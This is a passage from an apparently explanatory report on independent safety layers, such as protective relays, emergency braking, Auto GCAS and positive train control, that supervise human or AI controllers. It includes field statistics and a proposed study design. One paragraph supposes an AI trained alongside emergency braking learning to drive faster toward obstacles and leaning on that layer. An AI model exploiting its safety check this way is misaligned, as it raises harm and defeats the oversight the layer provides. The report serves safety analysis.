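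The standards mostly regulate the task, whoever or whatever performs it. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if it lost an element. Control rooms need certified operators. Cyber-security rules require protected perimeters around important control systems and formal control of changes to those systems. These rules apply to an AI that becomes part of such a system. But as of October 2026, no NERC standard in force appears to address AI by name, so none requires operators to put a runtime check between an AI and a breaker.

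Some changes still affect AI suppliers. For example, CIP-003-11, a revised standard that was awaiting approval in October 2025, would add controls on remote access to less critical sites, according to the compliance firm Certrec. A vendor would need this access to update its model remotely.

In a preliminary list of possible uses, NERC's 2024 comments also suggest that AI could adapt the settings of protection equipment, so that people wouldn't have to change them. This would weaken the second channel. If the same AI also controlled power flows, one error could both overload a line and raise the threshold at which the relay disconnects it. In TR 5469's terms, the AI would then be part of the safety function.

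### Whether AI can earn safety credit

Safety engineers disagree about whether an AI component can carry part of a safety claim or must sit behind conventional logic. CLEARSY, a French company that builds railway safety systems, takes the second view. In slides from January, CLEARSY (2026) says the usual safety demonstration is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to apply to machine learning, because nobody knows the design that training will produce.

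CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) proposes an alternative in which an AI examines camera images and reports that the track ahead is clear. An independent controller checks the report against rules about track geometry, such as gauge, curvature and whether the rails are parallel. Safety depends on the controller alone, so nobody has to justify the AI.

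This works only if the rules cover the hazard. A geometry check can reject the AI's output when it mistakes a fence for a rail, but it's less clear how the check would detect a person standing between two visible rails. If only the AI can detect that person, safety depends on the AI, even if the paperwork assigns responsibility for safety to the controller.

People who would give AI some credit begin their argument with tasks like this one, for which no adequate conventional program exists. They can partly answer the complaint that a neural network has no specification. TR 5469 mentions standards for equipment that detects people, which define the task by measurable properties, such as how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a set tolerance. Developers can test an AI against that definition as they would any other detector.

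Claims at the lower levels are also easier to support with testing. A detector would need 300 successful demands to support a failure rate below one in 100, and a test track can provide those. But 300 frames of one person walking are closer to a single demand than to 300. Summer results from a test track may also be a poor guide to performance in winter, and safe.trAIn could not demonstrate adequate protection against that kind of drift. The case for credit is therefore strongest for modest claims under narrow conditions, with monitoring to detect when those conditions change.

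An AI can also reduce risk when the company claims no safety credit for it. Suppose a second AI in the battery example warns of overcharging early enough to prevent half of the demands on the relay. The expected number of fires falls by half, but the company still buys a SIL 3 relay as if the warning didn't exist. If the company instead used the warning to justify a relay that fails on one demand in 1,000, it would have to prove that the warning works.

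When engineers can express a hazard as a limit on voltage, temperature or speed, they have little reason to count an AI toward the required risk reduction, because conventional logic can enforce the limit and is much easier to verify. Detecting people on an open line from a train at full speed can't be reduced to such a limit. A railway that refuses to count AI toward risk reduction for this task has to keep a human driver, who has no safety integrity level (SIL) either.

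## Field records of severity with and without an independent layer

A protective layer that intervenes at the slightest doubt can make failures more frequent and still reduce the harm they do. Suppose a system has ten failures a year. One is severe and does 100 units of harm, and the other nine do one unit each. Engineers then add such a layer, which cuts severe failures to one every ten years but often stops the system needlessly, raising the total to 30 failures a year.

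| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 10 | 30 |
| Severe failures a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harm from severe failures | 100 | 10 |
| Harm from mild failures | 9 | 29.9 |
| Total harm a year | 109 | 39.9 |
| Average harm per failure | 10.9 | 1.3 |

This result holds only if each mild failure does less than about 4.3 units of harm. If each did five units, the total would rise from 145 to about 160, and the operator would be better off without the layer.

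A short record can also mislead. If severe failures happen at random, a system without the layer still has a 37 percent chance of having none in a year. An operator who compared such a year with the first year under the layer would probably see nine failures without the layer and about 30 with it, and might remove it.

No published field record appears to compare severity with and without an independent layer for an AI controller. The best available records come from layers that supervise people or conventional equipment.

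### Automatic emergency braking

Emergency braking in ordinary cars has produced by far the most data. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* in 2025. The study combines nine carmakers' records of 98 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2023, with police crash reports from 16 states.

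The researchers didn't know how far each car had driven, so they used how often other drivers hit a group of cars from behind as a measure of how much that group was on the road. A car's own emergency braking should not affect how often this happens, but it should affect how often the car runs into the one ahead. If cars without the system hit the car ahead 800 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it did so 400 times, the system would have halved these crashes. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year.

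The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

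In the second row, "all crashes" means only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police records often omit pedestrian collisions in which nobody was hurt.

PARTS cannot determine whether the brakes prevented a serious crash or turned it into a minor one. But fatal and serious crashes fell by less than crashes overall, and they should have fallen by more if the main effect were to make crashes milder. The adjusted estimates imply that the share of crashes with a fatal or serious injury rose from 1.0 to about 1.1 percent, while in the raw counts it fell to 0.9 percent. Emergency braking clearly reduces the number of serious crashes, but it's unclear whether the crashes that remain are any less likely to be serious. PARTS suggests that many of the worst ones involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems weren't built to handle.

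Several things could distort the estimates. Newer cars crash less for reasons other than emergency braking, and by 2020 few new cars lacked it, so PARTS subtracted a correction from its estimates for those model years. It also had no data on whether drivers had left the system on, and police officers rather than doctors judged how badly people were hurt.

The substitute for mileage could exaggerate the benefit of a cautious layer and hide its main drawback. If cars with emergency braking sometimes brake needlessly, other drivers may hit them from behind more often, and the method would count those crashes as a sign of extra driving. If equipped cars were hit 5 percent more often for this reason, the true reduction in the first figure would be about 47 percent instead of 49. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage in support of its method, so the error is probably small.

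A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoids this problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle. Using police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020, it found that emergency braking cut the rate at which pickup trucks rear-ended other vehicles by 43 percent, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. That is close to the PARTS result, especially since PARTS found the system less effective in full-size pickups than in some other vehicles. However, registrations don't show how far each truck drove.

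The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller. Volvo's favourable simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors and covered one kind of encounter. On real roads, people step out from behind parked cars, sometimes in the dark or rain. Some cars in the PARTS comparison group also had ordinary emergency braking without the pedestrian function.

PARTS also found no statistically significant reduction in road-departure crashes among cars that only warned a driver who was drifting out of the lane. Cars that could also steer back had about 10 percent fewer road-departure crashes with moderate or worse injuries. This is consistent with a layer protecting better when it can act by itself, but the cars that steered were also newer on average, and the adjustment for age may be imperfect.

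All these layers supervised human drivers. In many newer cars, learned software detects obstacles in the camera images, so any AI involved was part of the layer that checked the driver.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional software that supervises a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

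Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

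Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), an article from the Air Force's research laboratory. That is about one aircraft every nine months since the rollout began in autumn 2014. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, also reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved.

The evidence that the system saved a particular pilot can be very strong, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. Such a save is also a clear case of lower severity, since the pilot still passes out but does not die. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses but 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system targets an unusually deadly type of accident.

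A list of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from this type of accident. If it also prevented 98 percent of the crashes, we would expect an average of 0.24 missed crashes for every 12 saves. If it prevented 75 percent, we would expect four. To distinguish between these rates, an analyst needs the number of equipped F-16s that still flew into the ground, which the published tallies don't include.

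There is no control group either. A fair comparison would need crash rates per flight hour for equipped and unequipped F-16s on similar missions. Comparing the years before and after 2014 is weaker because training, missions and the fleet may have changed.

DefenceTalk reported an earlier estimate that the system would save the US Air Force 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life. The 13 lives saved so far exceed that figure, but the comparison is only rough because they aren't all American. The pilot saved in May 2016 came from an allied country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*.

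No count of false activations in ordinary service appears to be public either. Castrejon describes a 2019 test in which an F-35 flew low over West Virginia to confirm that the system gave no false warnings. A count from ordinary service matters because pilots may turn off a system that activates when it shouldn't, and then lose its protection.

The Air Force also uses runtime assurance with experimental autonomous software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. A monitor confines the software to a reduced range of flight conditions, and a human pilot takes over if the aircraft leaves that range. This is closer to supervising an AI controller, but Castrejon gives no figures for how often the monitor intervened or what would have happened without it.

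### Positive train control

Positive train control is the US form of the train protection described earlier. Congress required it after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. It is designed to stop trains from colliding with each other, derailing because of excessive speed, entering work zones without permission, or running through wrongly set points.

Like other train protection, positive train control enforces a braking curve. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), it first warns the driver and brakes only if the driver doesn't respond in time. The driver then cannot release the brakes until the train has stopped. A false alarm that triggers the brakes therefore brings the train to a complete stop, which is a mild failure like those in the opening calculation.

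The equipment supervises human drivers and follows fixed rules. It doesn't detect broken rails, overheated wheel bearings or people on the track.

By the end of 2020, positive train control was working on all 57,536 miles (about 92,600 kilometres) of route where the law required it (Shepardson, 2020, *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had by then investigated 154 accidents over about five decades that it believed the technology could have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the magazine *Trains*. These failures were rare but severe, averaging about two deaths and 45 injuries per accident.

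If the old rate of about three accidents a year had continued, there would have been around 17 more between January 2021 and October 2026. If equipped lines had almost none, that would be strong evidence for the system. But the old rate is only a rough baseline, because the NTSB doesn't investigate every accident, and other improvements may have lowered the rate before 2020.

The industry's general statistics can't replace such a count. The American railroads' trade association reports that the overall train accident rate fell by 14 percent in 2025 and accidents caused by human error by 19.7 percent (AAR, 2026). Positive train control had been in full operation for four years by the start of 2025, so its introduction can't explain that year's drop. Accidents on main lines, where the system mostly operates, fell by only 2.8 percent, so much of the improvement was probably in yards and sidings.

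AAR's longer-term figures give even less reason to single out positive train control. Since 2005, accidents caused by human error have fallen by 41 percent, but those caused by faulty track have fallen by 53 percent. Investment in track may explain the decline in track-related accidents, and changes in training, traffic and staffing may have contributed to the decline in those caused by human error. *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress*, a university report, says positive train control has helped. This is plausible given how the equipment works, but overall accident rates can't show how much it contributed.

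A better analysis would count only the four types of accident that the system addresses, per train-mile, on the same lines before and after installation. Railroads installed the system on different lines at different times, so analysts could also compare equipped and unequipped lines in the same year. They would have to adjust for the priority railroads gave to the riskiest routes.

### Protective relays and remedial action schemes

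Protective relays can fail in three ways: by not tripping, tripping too late, or tripping when they shouldn't. NERC calls all three misoperations.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations of protection systems in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. WECC, NERC's regional body for the western grid, reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. The most common causes across North America were incorrect settings and relay failures.

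These rates depend on how many faults occur. In the north-eastern region, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024 while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, so the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent. If misoperations had stayed at 145, the rate would still have risen to 9.3 percent because the relays operated less often.

An unnecessary trip disconnects healthy equipment and shifts its load to the rest of the grid. If a relay fails to trip, the fault continues until relays further away disconnect a larger area. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies, describes a generator that stayed connected during a fault because staff had left the protection equipment in the wrong condition after working on it. The failure to trip could have damaged the generator.

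NERC gives each misoperation an impact score, which is the sum of weights for the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of misoperation. The maximum is 1, and the generator case scored 0.94. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of misoperations fell, but the typical score barely changed. The score estimates risk from these general categories and doesn't measure how many customers lost power.

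Large disturbances often involve misoperations. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission events that companies reported in 2024, or 57 percent. That share partly reflects which events get reported. If a relay correctly isolates one faulty line, the incident may be too small to report, but a second, unnecessary trip may make it large enough. The figure is good evidence that misoperations accompany larger disturbances, but it doesn't measure how much they add to a disturbance's size.

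Grid operators also use remedial action schemes, which carry out a planned response to a particular problem. Suppose two lines carry 1,000 megawatts from a power station, and each can carry up to 600. If one line fails, the scheme immediately disconnects 400 megawatts of generation so that the other isn't overloaded. If the scheme acts when both lines are working, the grid loses 400 megawatts unnecessarily. If it fails to act when a line is lost, the second line may trip too, and the grid loses all 1,000. NERC's misoperation rate measures the performance of protection systems, so it isn't a failure rate for these schemes.

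Every large grid uses relays, so there is no grid without them to compare against, and field records can't show how much harm relays prevent. They can show that relay misoperations accompany larger disturbances. The records cover conventional protection and don't isolate cases in which it corrected an AI. That may change, since a NERC working group on protection lists the use of AI in protection systems among its activities (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

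### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Relays can also help a failure spread even when they act as intended. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel on the blackout. The panel attributed it to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in power output, and generator disconnections in Spain. The panel did not list an AI controller among the causes.

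The voltage rose too high, and generators began to disconnect. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives part of the sequence from the panel's earlier factual report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five Spanish provinces disconnected, removing at least 930 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic schemes began to cut off customers |
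| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected |

Over-voltage protection disconnected some of the plants, but the panel did not yet know why most of them had disconnected. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, the final report also found that inverter protection disconnected rooftop solar panels.

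Each disconnection protected one plant from high voltage but could raise the voltage for the others. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Voltage can rise when such a generator disconnects, and it also rises when power lines carry less power.

An invented example shows how disconnections can spread. Suppose one solar plant disconnects when the voltage reaches 110 percent of its nominal value, a second at 111 percent, a third at 112 percent, and so on. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 percentage points, the first takes it to 111.5 percent and disconnects the second plant, which takes it to 113 percent and disconnects the third, until every plant has disconnected. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only half a point, it would settle at 110.5 percent after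 the first. The plants' settings are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from one plant's settings whether the grid was safe.

Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, cuts off customers when there is too little generation and the frequency falls. It operated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

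Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ECO News reported in *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) that the panel called this Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

The plants may still have needed to disconnect at some voltage, because high voltage can destroy equipment and a large transformer can take months to replace. The disconnections may have made the blackout larger but the recovery faster. One event isn't enough to measure that trade-off, and a count of customers without power would leave out the equipment that escaped damage.

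Large customers can create a similar problem when they protect themselves. In 2025, North American data centres twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association. A sudden drop in demand raises frequency and voltage, so a response that keeps a data centre running can disturb the grid around it.

### How far the records apply to AI controllers

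The mechanisms in these records carry over to AI controllers better than the percentages do. The terrain is the same whether a pilot is unconscious or a program has made a mistake, and a train needs the same distance to stop whoever is driving. The percentages carry over less well because the share of failures a layer catches depends on when the main controller fails.

Human drivers often crash because they are distracted, and distraction doesn't affect a radar sensor. An AI controller's errors, however, may cluster in unfamiliar conditions, where the independent layer may also be weaker. For example, a layer might catch 90 percent of errors in ordinary conditions but only 30 percent in unfamiliar ones.

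| Main controller | Errors in ordinary conditions | Errors in unfamiliar conditions | Errors the layer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 10% | 84% |
| AI | 20% | 80% | 42% |

In the table, the same layer catches half as large a share of the AI's errors as of human errors. These numbers are invented, but PARTS found emergency braking less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. Some AI errors could also be easier to catch than human ones, so the layer could instead catch a larger share of the AI's errors. Finding out requires recording when the AI fails.

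Failures can also cluster across devices. Human drivers mostly look away from the road at different moments, but if a thousand cars run the same software, one unfamiliar situation can make many of them fail together, as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. Average crash rates for human-driven cars contain little information about such events.

The layer may also change how the AI behaves. If engineers train the AI with emergency braking switched on, it may learn to approach obstacles faster, because the braking prevents crashes for which it would otherwise be penalized. The layer would then have to act more often, and its occasional failures would cause more harm.

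### What a direct comparison would have to measure

The simplest design would run the same AI controller in two groups, one with the layer and one without. Malik's simulated grid experiments did roughly this, but they measured survival time and line loading. A field study would need to record:

- the severe and mild failures in each group, with the harm from each
- the hours or kilometres of operation, so that differences in use don't distort the comparison
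- every intervention, including needless ones and any harm they caused to others
- failures that the layer missed
- the conditions at the time, and whether the AI and the layer shared a faulty sensor or map.

The study would also have to keep the AI's software fixed, or track every update, because a better AI could otherwise make the layer look useful. It would need enough severe failures to compare the two groups. In the opening example, ten systems running for a year in each group would produce about ten severe failures without the layer and one with it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. If the AI failed severely only once in 100 years without the layer, each group would need about 1,000 years of combined operation to produce the same numbers. A large robotaxi fleet could accumulate that within months, but a national grid could not, because each country has only one.

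Switching off a working safety layer on public roads would also be hard to justify. Developers could run a new layer in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done but cannot act, while the existing protection and a human driver remain in place. This gives a good count of false alarms, because developers can check whether anything went wrong without the intervention. It gives weaker evidence about prevented harm, because the driver may act first.

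Operators could also introduce the layer at randomly chosen sites or in randomly chosen vehicles first, and use those still waiting for it as a control group. A grid company could do this with individual batteries or voltage controllers, but it would also have to measure the surrounding network, because a study that looked only at each plant would have counted the Iberian plants that disconnected to protect their equipment as successes.
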